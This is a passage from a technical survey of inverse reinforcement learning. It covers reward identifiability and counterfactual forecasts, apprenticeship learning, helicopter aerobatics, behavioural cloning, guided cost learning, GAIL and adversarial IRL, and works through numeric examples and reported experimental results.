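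In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland and colleagues build on the two-environment result and treat identifying a reward and generalising from it as separate questions. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that conditions that guarantee transfer when the observer knows the experts' policies exactly no longer guarantee it when the observer has only a sample. In the school where 5% fail, for example, knowing the exact share of 67% would identify r(B), but an estimate from 1,000 students is nearly useless. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove guarantees for learning transferable rewards from finite demonstrations, but they note in a later paper that these require the demonstrations to cover all states.

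### Forecasts that every fitting reward shares

Some forecasts are the same under every reward that fits, so the observer can make them without any of these remedies. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a general framework for finding them. They derive conditions under which the data determine forecasts about changes to rewards and to the set of available options, and an earlier version also covers welfare. They apply the framework to a simulated market that firms enter and leave and to data on agricultural land use, and find in both that the data determine some forecasts but not others.

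If a bonus of known size raises the job's reward by 0.5, the advantage of studying falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and the share who study falls to 57%. The forecast is the same under the true, log-π and shaped rewards.

The log-π and shaped rewards both give wrong forecasts when the change is proportional. Cutting the true reward for graduate work by a tenth lowers it from 2 to 1.8, and the true share who study falls to 65%. The log-π reward for graduate work is 0, so the cut doesn't change it and the forecast stays at 69%. The shaped reward rises from −1 to −0.9, so its forecast rises to 71%.

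Forecasts from the log-π reward stay correct when an option is removed, as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose graduates can choose between two jobs with rewards of 2 and 1. Then 75% of students go on to study, and 73% of graduates take the better job. If that job disappears, V(B) falls from 2.31 to 1. Studying is then worth 0.9, and 47.5% study. Under the log-π reward, V(B) falls by the same amount, from 0 to log 0.27 = −1.31, so the forecast is also 47.5%.

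In this case, losing the better job reduces the share who study exactly as much as a failure rate of one half did when there was only one graduate job. The log-π reward correctly forecasts the effect of losing the job, but not the effect of the failure rate. The share of graduates who took the worse job determines how much they lose without the better one. But how much a student loses by not graduating depends on the level of V(B), which choices do not determine.

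When the data do not determine a forecast, an observer can still report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that the data determine only a narrow set of forecasts exactly, and they derive bounds under mild restrictions on quantities such as average welfare. If the observer assumes only that graduate work is better than leaving with nothing, the share who study when half fail must be below 69%. If r(B) lies between 1 and 3, the share is between 37% and 59%. Each extra restriction narrows the range, so a reader can see how much of the conclusion depends on the assumptions.

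### Confidence intervals without a known reward

Van der Laan and colleagues use the log-π reward in place of the true one. Their first theorem states that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies under the same transition probabilities and discount factor. With the log-π reward, always studying is worth −0.37 and always taking the job −1.17, so the difference is 0.8, the same as with the true rewards. If the transition probabilities change so that half fail, the true difference becomes −0.1, but the log-π reward still gives 0.8.

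To estimate such differences from data with many variables, one can fit a flexible machine learning model of the choice probabilities, take logarithms and compute policy values. But flexible models make systematic errors that shrink slowly, so the usual confidence intervals would be centred on the wrong value. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore add a correction that averages the model's errors on the recorded choices and transitions, giving more weight to situations that the policy under study would visit often. After the correction, mainly products of errors remain. With 10,000 trajectories, two errors of 0.1 contribute only about 0.01, which is the size of ordinary sampling error, and this contribution becomes negligible if the errors shrink slightly faster. The method requires every action to have a positive probability in every state.

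In simulations with four actions and two continuous state variables, the correction reduced the average error at 10,000 trajectories from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent who adapts to a restricted set of options. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 97.0% and 94.3% of 300 runs, respectively. With 2,500 trajectories, the intervals for the adapting agent contained it in only 90% of runs.

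They also applied the method to two older economic studies. One concerns 731 episodes of acute illness in a 1987 American survey, in which employed people decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. If patients could not see a doctor in the first three days, the model forecasts about 0.22 fewer visits per episode, discounted over time. The economist Donna Gilleskie also forecast a substantial fall in her 1998 study. Nobody imposed the restriction and counted the visits, so this shows only that the two models agree.

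The other application covers 2,104 couples who chose each year between no contraception, temporary contraception and sterilisation. Removing sterilisation has almost no effect on forecast births, because most couples who would have chosen it switch to temporary contraception. This result is partly due to the softmax rule. Unless future values change, the rule divides a removed option's share among the others in proportion to their own shares, whether or not the people who chose it would divide that way.

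Removing an option raises the estimated value of the policy in both applications, by 0.38 to 0.41 in the illness study. The calculation counts only r(s,a) and leaves out the taste shocks, so it misses whatever people lose if those shocks are real benefits. The increase therefore does not mean that patients are better off without early visits to a doctor.

The illness study also shows that the estimated rewards are much more sensitive to assumptions than the comparisons are. As the assumed discount factor rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the estimated gain from the restriction barely changes. But when van der Laan and colleagues set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero, their estimate of the reward for staying at home without seeing one at the start of an illness rises from 0.18 to 0.86.

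## Apprenticeship learning: performing as well as a demonstrator without knowing its reward

Performing a task as well as a demonstrator requires much less than recovering a reward well enough to predict choices, which takes strong assumptions or a second environment. Two policies with the same feature expectations (the expected discounted total of each feature) earn the same expected total reward under every reward function that is a weighted sum of those features. Abbeel and Ng based their 2004 algorithm on a version of this result for policies whose feature expectations match only approximately.

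Suppose the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and write μ_D for the demonstrator's feature expectations. Then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_D| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_D‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_D‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. A learner whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's therefore earns a total within ε of the demonstrator's, whatever the weights are. For example, if the demonstrator always studies and the learner studies 95% of the time, the gap is 0.04 in wages and 0.05 in effort, a distance of 0.064. No permitted weights can make the learner lose more than that. Under the true weights of (1, 0), it loses 0.04.

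### The algorithm

The algorithm needs recorded trajectories, the transition probabilities (or a simulator) and a method for finding the best policy under a given reward. It estimates μ_D by averaging over the trajectories, starts a list with an arbitrary policy, and repeats these steps:

1. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outscores every policy on the list by the largest margin t.
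2. Stop if t is at most ε.
3. Otherwise, find the best policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the list and return to step 1.

Ng and Russell's 2000 trajectory algorithm had a similar loop but no stopping rule. It also summed the demonstrator's leads over all earlier policies, whereas Abbeel and Ng maximise the smallest lead. Step 1 is the same calculation a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to find the widest gap between two groups of points.

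The 100 students, of whom 69 study, can be treated as one demonstrator with feature expectations of 1.55 for wages and 0.69 for effort. If the first policy on the list is to take the job, which has feature expectations of (1, 0), the demonstrator leads by (0.55, 0.69). The best weights point in that direction, (0.62, 0.78), and the margin is 0.88. Studying is the best policy under these weights, so it is added to the list. The algorithm then stops, because whichever of the two policies the weights favour does at least as well as the demonstrator.

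Neither policy matches the demonstrator on its own. The algorithm guarantees only that, for any weights, some policy comes within ε of the demonstrator, and which one depends on the unknown weights. A designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the learner can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. Choosing the studying policy with probability 0.69 gives exactly the demonstrator's feature expectations. With k features, a mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies, so a designer with 15 features has at most 16 to inspect.

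Abbeel and Ng also give a projection variant, which replaces the search for the best margin with simple arithmetic. It stores the feature expectations of the current mixture as a single point and uses μ_D minus this point as the weights. After finding the best policy for those weights, it moves the point to the position closest to μ_D on the line through the point and the new policy's feature expectations.

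For example, a robot can stay at home, deliver to depot A or deliver to depot B each day, and the features are the shares of days spent on each delivery. The demonstrator goes to A on 60% of days and to B on 40%, so μ_D = (0.6, 0.4). The algorithm starts with a robot that always stays at home, at (0, 0), so the first weights are (0.6, 0.4) and the best policy is always to visit A, at (1, 0). The closest point to μ_D on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is (0.6, 0), at a distance of 0.4. The new weights are (0, 0.4), so the best policy is always to visit B. The distance falls to 0.21 in this round and 0.17 in the next. The margin version would have stopped after finding both delivery policies, because it can combine all the policies on its list at once.

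### The guarantees

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

(k / ((1−γ)²ε²)) log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ),

for features between 0 and 1. Each round shrinks the largest possible distance to μ_D by at least a fixed factor for as long as the distance exceeds ε. They also prove that

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1−γ))²) log(2k/δ)

recorded trajectories are enough for the learner to come within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ.

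With ten features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 12,000 trajectories, even though the permitted loss is a tenth of the largest possible total reward. The bound covers the worst case, and the tests needed far less data. It is useful because it doesn't depend on the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy, as the University of Toronto slides point out. For example, a driver's response to every arrangement of traffic is hard to write down, but the driver may care about only a few things.

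### The grid and the highway

The first test used a grid of 128 × 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks of 16 × 16. A few randomly chosen blocks carried rewards. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. The learner had one feature per block, and the demonstrator was optimal. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three ways of copying the demonstrator. The first repeated the demonstrator's action in any state that appeared in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. The second always took the demonstrator's most common action in each block. The third chose actions at random, in the proportions observed in that block.

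The algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few trajectories, far fewer than the copying methods needed. The block rules never reached that level, because one rule per block cannot express the demonstrator's policy. Telling the algorithm which blocks carried rewards, but not how large those rewards were, further reduced the data it needed.

The comparison favours the algorithm. Its features described the true reward exactly, it was given the transition probabilities, and Abbeel and Ng scored it by the best policy on its list, which a user without the true reward could not identify with certainty. The copying method that treated each state separately had 16,384 states to learn and could not generalise between them. The test therefore shows how much a correct, short description of the reward helps, but a more capable copying method would have narrowed the gap.

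The second test was a simulated highway on which the car always drove at 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or onto the verge on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. One of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds and the researchers chose one of the resulting policies by inspection.

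| Style demonstrated | Time in collision: demonstrator | Time in collision: learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

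The learned weights make sense, although the theory does not guarantee that they will. For the driver who ignored other cars, the collision weight was near zero and the middle-lane weight was 0.81. The learner matched the driver who hit as many cars as possible less closely, spending 32% of the time in the middle lane compared with the driver's 47%. Since nobody wrote down a true reward for these styles, Abbeel and Ng could compare feature totals and videos but could not measure how much reward the learner lost.

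### Helicopters

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) applied the approach to a much harder problem, flying a radio-controlled helicopter, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*. Their reward had 24 features, mostly squared errors in position, speed and orientation and squared changes in the controls. They recorded a human pilot and ran the 2004 algorithm to find the weights, but flying with those weights was often unsafe. So they adjusted the weights by hand, raising or lowering those for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For the flips, choosing the first weights took about an hour. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it had not done in the pilot's flips, so they increased the penalty on rapid control changes.

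One likely reason for the unsafe weights is that the algorithm's intermediate policies can be extreme, like the robot that visits depot A every day. Mixing extreme policies gives the right averages in a simulator, but on a real helicopter each policy has to fly a whole run.

The hand-adjusted controllers performed the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed, and two kinds of funnel. A funnel is a fast sideways circle flown with the helicopter pitched steeply. In the funnel with the tail towards the centre, the helicopter kept its root mean square position error within 1.5 metres for twelve circuits, while expert pilots can keep this up for one or two circuits.

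By 2010 the team had switched to learning the pilot's intended path. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre and used the best five or so. They assumed that each demonstration was a noisy copy of a single intended path, flown at a varying pace. Their program alternates between lining up the demonstrations in time and estimating the path that best explains them all. It also learns corrections to a model of the helicopter's motion, specific to each part of the manoeuvre. The reward penalises departures from the estimated path.

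The method still needed a lot of human input. The researchers chose the penalties, although they found that a wide range worked. They told the program that flips should stay in one place and that loops should lie in a vertical plane. For "chaos", in which the helicopter flips while spinning about its own vertical axis, the pilot demonstrated only ordinary flips. The researchers set the spin at 320 degrees per second and redesigned the controller to handle it.

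Learned paths gave markedly better results than hand-specified ones. For rolls on the spot, the spread in position fell from about 4.6 to 2.3 metres. The team had repeatedly failed to write down a path for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum, but the learned path worked on the first attempt. The helicopter also landed 25 times without engine power and without damage. The pilot, whom Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* names as Garett Oku, judged in the later work that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations. His errors differed from one attempt to the next, so the program could estimate what he had been trying to do.

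Having a goal also helped in conditions outside the demonstrations. The controller re-planned the next two seconds of flight twenty times a second. In a wind of about 20 miles per hour, a gust during a tic-toc pushed the helicopter so far off course that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back, but it still completed the manoeuvre. Copying the pilot's control movements would not have produced that turn. The flights are good evidence for learning a goal from demonstrations, but not for the 2004 algorithm's automatic choice of weights.

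### Features, mixtures and the cost of each round

The guarantee depends on how well the features capture the true reward. If they leave out a part that adds or subtracts up to 0.1 per step, and γ is 0.9, the learner can lose up to 2 × 0.1 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 2 beyond ε, because that part can help the demonstrator and hurt the learner at every step. Adding features reduces this risk, but the bound on the number of demonstrations needed grows slightly faster than the number of features.

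Different behaviours can also have the same feature totals. For example, a driver might move between the right and middle lanes according to the traffic and spend 60% of the time in the right one. A learner that spends 60% of its time on trips entirely in the right lane, and the rest on trips entirely in the middle lane, has the same lane totals. Including collisions among the features rules out this learner only if staying in one lane causes more of them. The maximum-entropy rule picks one of the matching policies, but it can also go wrong if an important feature is missing.

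In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, raised a different objection: a learner that matches a bad demonstrator will be almost as bad. They assumed that the designer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of it is always better, and scaled the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. The learner then chooses a mixture of policies, ψ, to solve

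v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_D ].

This is a game in which an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst against the demonstrator. For any fixed weights, the best policy for those weights does at least as well as the demonstrator. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has the same value whichever player moves first, so a single mixture of policies does at least as well as the demonstrator for all weights, and v* cannot be negative. If v* is positive, the learner beats the demonstrator by at least v*, whatever the true weights are.

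Suppose graduates can choose between jobs that pay 2 and 1, and the demonstrator studies and then takes the worse one. The demonstrator's wage total is 0.9 and their effort is 1. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduces both totals. If we assume only that wages are good and effort is bad, the best mixture is to study and take the better job half the time, and take the early job the other half. Its wage total is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.4 and its effort is 0.5, so it beats the demonstrator by 0.5 on each feature, and v* = 0.5.

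Syed and Schapire find such a mixture iteratively. They start with equal weights on the features, compute the best policy for those weights, reduce each feature's weight in proportion to how well the policy did on it, and repeat. Each new policy therefore concentrates on the features where earlier policies did worst. The output is an equal mixture of all the policies found. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's bound. Going from ten features to a hundred doubles the number of rounds, while Abbeel and Ng's bound grows twentyfold.

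"A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning" compares its algorithm, MWAL, with the projection algorithm in a driving simulator. One demonstrator drove fast and didn't mind collisions, with 1.1 per second. The projection algorithm also had 1.1 collisions per second, while MWAL had 0.5 at the same speed. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash, with 2.23 collisions per second. The projection algorithm copied this exactly, while MWAL drove at medium speed with no collisions.

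The improvement comes from the designer's knowledge of the signs rather than from the demonstrations. The method also produced a car that avoided every collision when it had no demonstrator. If a sign is wrong, the learner will wrongly change something the demonstrator did on purpose. A designer who is unsure of a sign can include both the feature and its negative, but then v* is zero and the learner can again only imitate the demonstrator.

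All these methods still have to solve a decision problem in every round. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most current IRL algorithms as the same kind of two-step loop. When the learner has to find the best policy by trial and error, it may need about a million attempts for a task that has 20 steps with two choices each and only one sequence that earns a reward. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies a remedy in which practice runs begin from states in the demonstrations. If the learner starts one step from the end, then two, and so on, it needs about 40 attempts.

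The remedy can fail if the learner cannot do what the demonstrator does. For example, a humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to reach that point itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it helps to also start practice runs from states that good policies within the learner's abilities would reach. Their tests on simulated control and locomotion tasks support this. Such states can come from recordings of less skilled robots.

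### Against behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning avoids all this work by learning the demonstrator's action in each state directly, but the record covers only states the demonstrator reached. If a clone errs with probability 0.01 on each step in familiar states and never recovers after its first error, it spends about 37 of 100 steps off course on average, compared with one if it could recover immediately. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, gives the classic bound, in which the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps because errors accumulate along the trajectory.

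The usual argument for IRL over cloning is that a learner practising in the environment sees the states its own mistakes lead to. DAgger, a method from 2011, gets the same benefit without a reward by asking the demonstrator what to do in the states the learner reaches. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues note that this works only if the demonstrator is available to answer and the mistakes are recoverable.

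Recent work has weakened the case against cloning when the learner chooses among a fixed set of actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that fitting the clone by maximum likelihood gives tight bounds on the lost reward, provided the clone can represent the demonstrator's policy and the set of policies it can represent is not too large. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that, with this training objective, the lost reward need not grow with the length of the task. The older guarantees for IRL, including Syed and Schapire's, grow with the square of the number of steps, so in theory they are no better than the classic bound for cloning.

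*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the system is stable by itself, because the imperfect policy and the system amplify each other's errors. According to the paper on action chunking, no change to the learning procedure alone can prevent this. It studies two other remedies, which are committing to several actions at a time and collecting demonstrations that include some exploration. How much practice in the environment would help in such systems is an open question.

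The argument for practice is strongest when the learner cannot copy the demonstrator everywhere. For example, a self-driving car may not recognise a police officer's hand gestures, and a robot's limbs differ from a person's. Such a learner has to make some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that it can only find out which ones badly hurt performance by interacting with the environment. They prove that IRL with practice runs from the demonstrator's states avoids the quadratic build-up of errors, even when none of the learner's policies equals the demonstrator's, if those policies are good enough at improving on one another in those states.

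*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) recommends behaviour cloning for imitating a demonstrator in an unchanged environment, where it is often sufficient and needs less data and computation than recovering the reward. It recommends recovering the reward to predict how the demonstrator would respond to a change, such as a new recommendation algorithm or a financial incentive.

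The weights from apprenticeship learning are not a safe substitute for that reward because, like those from Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm, they only have to explain the recorded behaviour. If half the students failed, studying would still score higher than the job under the weights found for them (0.62, 0.78), but the job would score higher under the true weights.

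## Tests where the true reward is known: simulated robots and language models

With human demonstrators, a researcher can check an inferred reward only against what people do. Rewards of 2 and 20 for graduate work both pass that check as long as nothing changes. To compare an inferred reward with the true one, the researcher must have written the true one. Researchers usually write a reward for a simulated task, train a program on it by reinforcement learning, and give the IRL method the program's recorded behaviour but not the reward. They can then compare the inferred reward with the hidden one, or train a new program on the inferred reward and score that program with the hidden one. The new program must learn in a changed environment for this score to show whether the inferred reward transfers.

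### Guided cost learning

Maximum-entropy IRL has to add up exp(r(τ)), the exponential of the total reward, over every possible path τ. Nobody can list all the paths of a robot arm that moves continuously. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore estimate the sum Z from a sample of paths. With rewards in place of their costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, the method minimises

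−(1/N) Σ r(τ_i) + log [ (1/M) Σ exp(r(τ_j)) / q(τ_j) ].

The first sum runs over the N demonstrations and the second over M sampled paths. q(τ) is the probability that the sampler produces path τ. Dividing by q corrects for paths the sampler produces too often.

The student's two paths, studying and the job, are worth 1.8 and 1, so Z = e^1.8 + e^1 = 8.77. A sampler that picks each path half the time gets 6.05/0.5 = 12.1 from studying and 2.72/0.5 = 5.44 from the job, which average 8.77. But a sampler that studies only once in a thousand runs will usually produce 100 paths without any studying, and its estimate will be 2.72. The method could then keep raising the reward for studying, because the estimate of Z would not rise to stop it. Finn and colleagues saw this problem with small batches, where the objective often became unbounded until they added the demonstrations to the sampled paths.

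The sampler therefore has to concentrate on paths with high reward under the current estimate, and the best sampler is the softmax policy for that reward. In each round, guided cost learning runs the robot a few times, updates the reward with all the paths collected so far, and then improves the policy slightly under the new reward.

The reward is a neural network that takes the robot's raw state as input, with 3,000 to 16,000 parameters in the simulated tests. A network this flexible can fit a few dozen demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added two preferences to choose among the possible fits. One penalises sudden changes in the reward along a path. The other favours rewards that rise steadily during a demonstration, which assumes that the demonstrator is always making progress towards a goal.

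"Guided Cost Learning" tested its method on three simulated tasks: moving around obstacles, reaching with a jointed arm and inserting a peg into a hole. The method generally learned harder tasks than earlier sampling methods could. Extra samples did not help the earlier methods, because they drew all their samples from one fixed distribution.

The clearest evidence about transfer comes from a real PR2 robot. Its tasks had no true reward, so the measure was success rate. People guided the robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of placing a plate in a rack and of pouring almonds into a cup. In the plate task, the policy learned along with the reward succeeded every time, as did new policies trained on the finished reward for other positions in the rack. In the almond task, the policy learned along with the reward succeeded 84.7% of the time, but new policies trained on the finished reward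 succeeded only 34%.

Finn and colleagues conclude that on complex tasks the learned rewards explain the demonstrations only locally. They suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward. They also tried to learn a reward directly from camera pixels, but the demonstrations didn't constrain it enough.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

If the reward is going to be thrown away, a method might as well skip it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out what remains of IRL when one does. They describe a policy by its occupancies, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

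ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s).

When 69% of students study, the occupancies are 0.69 for studying, 0.31 for the job and 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62 for graduate work. The policy's value is the sum of each occupancy times its reward. Two policies with the same occupancies therefore earn the same total under every reward function, including those that no list of features can express.

Ho and Ermon prove that if maximum-entropy IRL places no restriction on the reward, the best policy for the recovered reward has exactly the demonstrator's occupancies. The reward is only an intermediate quantity in this calculation, like the penalty weights in the feature-matching problem. Restricting the reward to weighted sums of features gives the apprenticeship methods of Abbeel and Ng or of Syed and Schapire, depending on which weights are allowed.

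Exact matching is impractical with recorded data, because a large environment has many states that the demonstrations never visited, and the learner would have to avoid them all. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, uses a classifier instead. The classifier D(s,a) estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. Training pits the two against each other:

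minimise over π, maximise over D: E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_dem[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π),

where E_dem averages over the demonstrations and λ is the weight on the entropy bonus. The learner treats log D as a cost, so it earns more by acting in ways that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. Generative adversarial networks, which had recently succeeded at producing realistic images, work in the same way.

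If the learner studies half the time and the demonstrators study 69% of the time, the best classifier gives D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.69) = 0.42 for studying and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.31) = 0.62 for the job. The costs are then −0.87 and −0.48, so the learner shifts towards studying. When the learner also studies 69% of the time, D is 0.5 for both actions and their costs are equal. Once GAIL has matched the demonstrators, its classifier therefore contains no information about the reward.

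Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks with known rewards. They trained the demonstrators with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded trajectories of about 50 steps each. All the methods trained neural network policies of the same design. The table gives scores under the true reward for three of the tasks, using the smallest set of demonstrations.

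| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Abbeel and Ng's reward class | Syed and Schapire's reward class | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

On the ant, a simulated four-legged robot, both apprenticeship methods scored far below the −70 of a policy that moves at random. Ho and Ermon attribute such failures to the restricted rewards, because matching weighted sums of the features guarantees little if no such sum explains what the demonstrator does. The features in these tasks were not chosen to fit the true reward, as they were in the feature tests on Abbeel and Ng's grid.

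Cloning did better than GAIL on one task, in which a small arm reaches for a point. With 18 demonstrations, cloning scored −4.8, close to the demonstrator's −4.1, while GAIL scored −8.3 without an entropy bonus and −5.0 with the best bonus tried. GAIL also needs training in the simulator, which cloning does not. On the humanoid task, it took 75 million simulator steps to learn from 80 demonstrations containing about 4,000 steps in total.

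### A classifier that contains a reward

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) keeps the contest between learner and classifier but builds a reward into the classifier. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the form

D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a|s) ),

where D is now the probability that a step came from the demonstrator, and π is the learner's current policy. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Averaged over the learner's actions, this is f plus an entropy bonus, so f takes the place of the reward in maximum-entropy IRL.

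When the learner has matched the demonstrator, the classifier can only guess, so D is 0.5 everywhere. Then exp(f) = π(a|s), so f = log π(a|s). For the student, f is −0.37 for studying and −1.17 for the job. This is the log-π reward that predicts no change when half the students fail. Kang points out that AIRL has by then learned only what the choice probabilities already contain.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward term g and a shaping term:

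f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

They hoped that h would absorb the shaping and leave the true reward in g. Their theorem says that g(s) = r(s) + constant and h(s) = V(s) + constant under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- Each action has one certain outcome.
- The states are linked. Two states have a direct link if some state can reach both in one step, and a chain of such links must connect every state to every other.
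- Training reaches the exact optimum.

The proof compares two expressions for f. For a state-only reward, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to the split form and rearranging gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ[ V(s′) − h(s′) ].

The left side depends only on s, so V − h must be the same at every state that s can reach in one step. The chain of links extends this to all states, so h = V + c for some constant c, and substituting back gives g = r + (1 − γ)c. The links exist if the agent can stay put in any state and can eventually get from any state to any other. If states alternate between day and night, no links connect day states to night states, because no state leads to both.

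Kang shows that every condition is needed. The student violates the condition on the reward, since studying has a reward of 0 and the job has a reward of 1 in the same state. With h set to zero at the end, the split still fits the choices exactly, but g(B) is 0.89 instead of 2, the same error that any state-only reward makes for this student. The student also violates the condition on links, because no action leads back to state A. The data determine only the difference h(A) − g(A), which is 1.17, so g(A) could have any value.

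Letting g depend on the action does not help, because g can then include any amount of shaping. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts in state S and can go to A, where it earns 1 before returning, or to B, where it loses 1. A reward that pays +1 for choosing "a" in S and −1 for choosing "b" produces the same behaviour. If the destinations are swapped, so that "a" leads to B, an agent with the true reward switches to "b", but an agent with the inferred reward keeps choosing "a" and loses 1 on every trip.

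When outcomes are uncertain, the split form generally cannot fit every step, because it varies with the next state while log π(a|s) is a single number for each state and action. Kang describes a 2024 variant by Zhan and colleagues that removes this mismatch by averaging over next states with a learned model. Uncertain outcomes can still leave the averaged equation with many solutions. Suppose one action always leads to state Y and another leads to X or Z with equal probability. Raising h by 0 at X, 1 at Y and 2 at Z raises its average by 1 under both actions, so observing which action is chosen cannot rule out this change. The inferred rewards of X, Y and Z would shift along with h.

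*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still states the recovery result for rewards that depend only on the state. In 2026, Kang returned to anchor actions for the rest of his notes because they can be used to identify rewards that depend on the action, without requiring deterministic transitions or linked states.

### Changing the maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states and four actions, where the reward was 1 for acting from one particular state and 0 otherwise. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant. With a g that could depend on the action, it recovered a shaped version. When they replaced the transition probabilities, the state-only reward still led to optimal behaviour, while the other reward led to behaviour only slightly better than random. The theorem applies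 only to deterministic transitions, so if the random transition tables included stochastic ones, as such tables usually do, the result goes beyond what the theorem covers.

In a larger test, a simulated point had to get around a wall in a maze to reach a goal. The way around was on the left during the demonstrations, and Fu and colleagues then moved the wall so that it was on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. GAIL's policy and the rewards that depended on the action sent the point along the old, blocked route.

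In the hardest test, they trained a simulated ant to run forwards, inferred a reward from its behaviour, and then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The old gait no longer worked, so a learner needed a reward that favoured moving forwards rather than the old leg movements. The table gives mean scores over five runs under the true reward. GAN-GCL is an adversarial version of guided cost learning that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps.

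| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward, with new training | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only, with new training | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only, with new training | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action, with new training | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy from the healthy ant | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs. With the GAN-GCL rewards or GAIL's old policy, it did not move forwards. But the ant's score with the AIRL reward, 130.3, was only 41% of its score when the same learning algorithm used the true reward. Fu and colleagues describe the transferred behaviour as optimal or near-optimal, which fits the results on the small random problems much better than those for the ant.

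GAN-GCL's failure is weak evidence about shaping, because it could not learn most of the original tasks either. Its classifier easily overfitted the trajectories. GAIL is a fairer comparison, since its policy was close to optimal on the healthy ant.

Restricting AIRL's reward to depend only on the state makes transfer possible but can worsen imitation when the environment does not change. In standard imitation tests with 50 demonstrations, AIRL with an unrestricted reward roughly equalled GAIL. On the half-cheetah, it scored 1,840, against 1,643 for GAIL and 1,811 for the demonstrator. With a state-only reward, it scored 892. Rewards for simulated running usually include a penalty for the force used, which depends on the action, so a state-only reward cannot represent them exactly.

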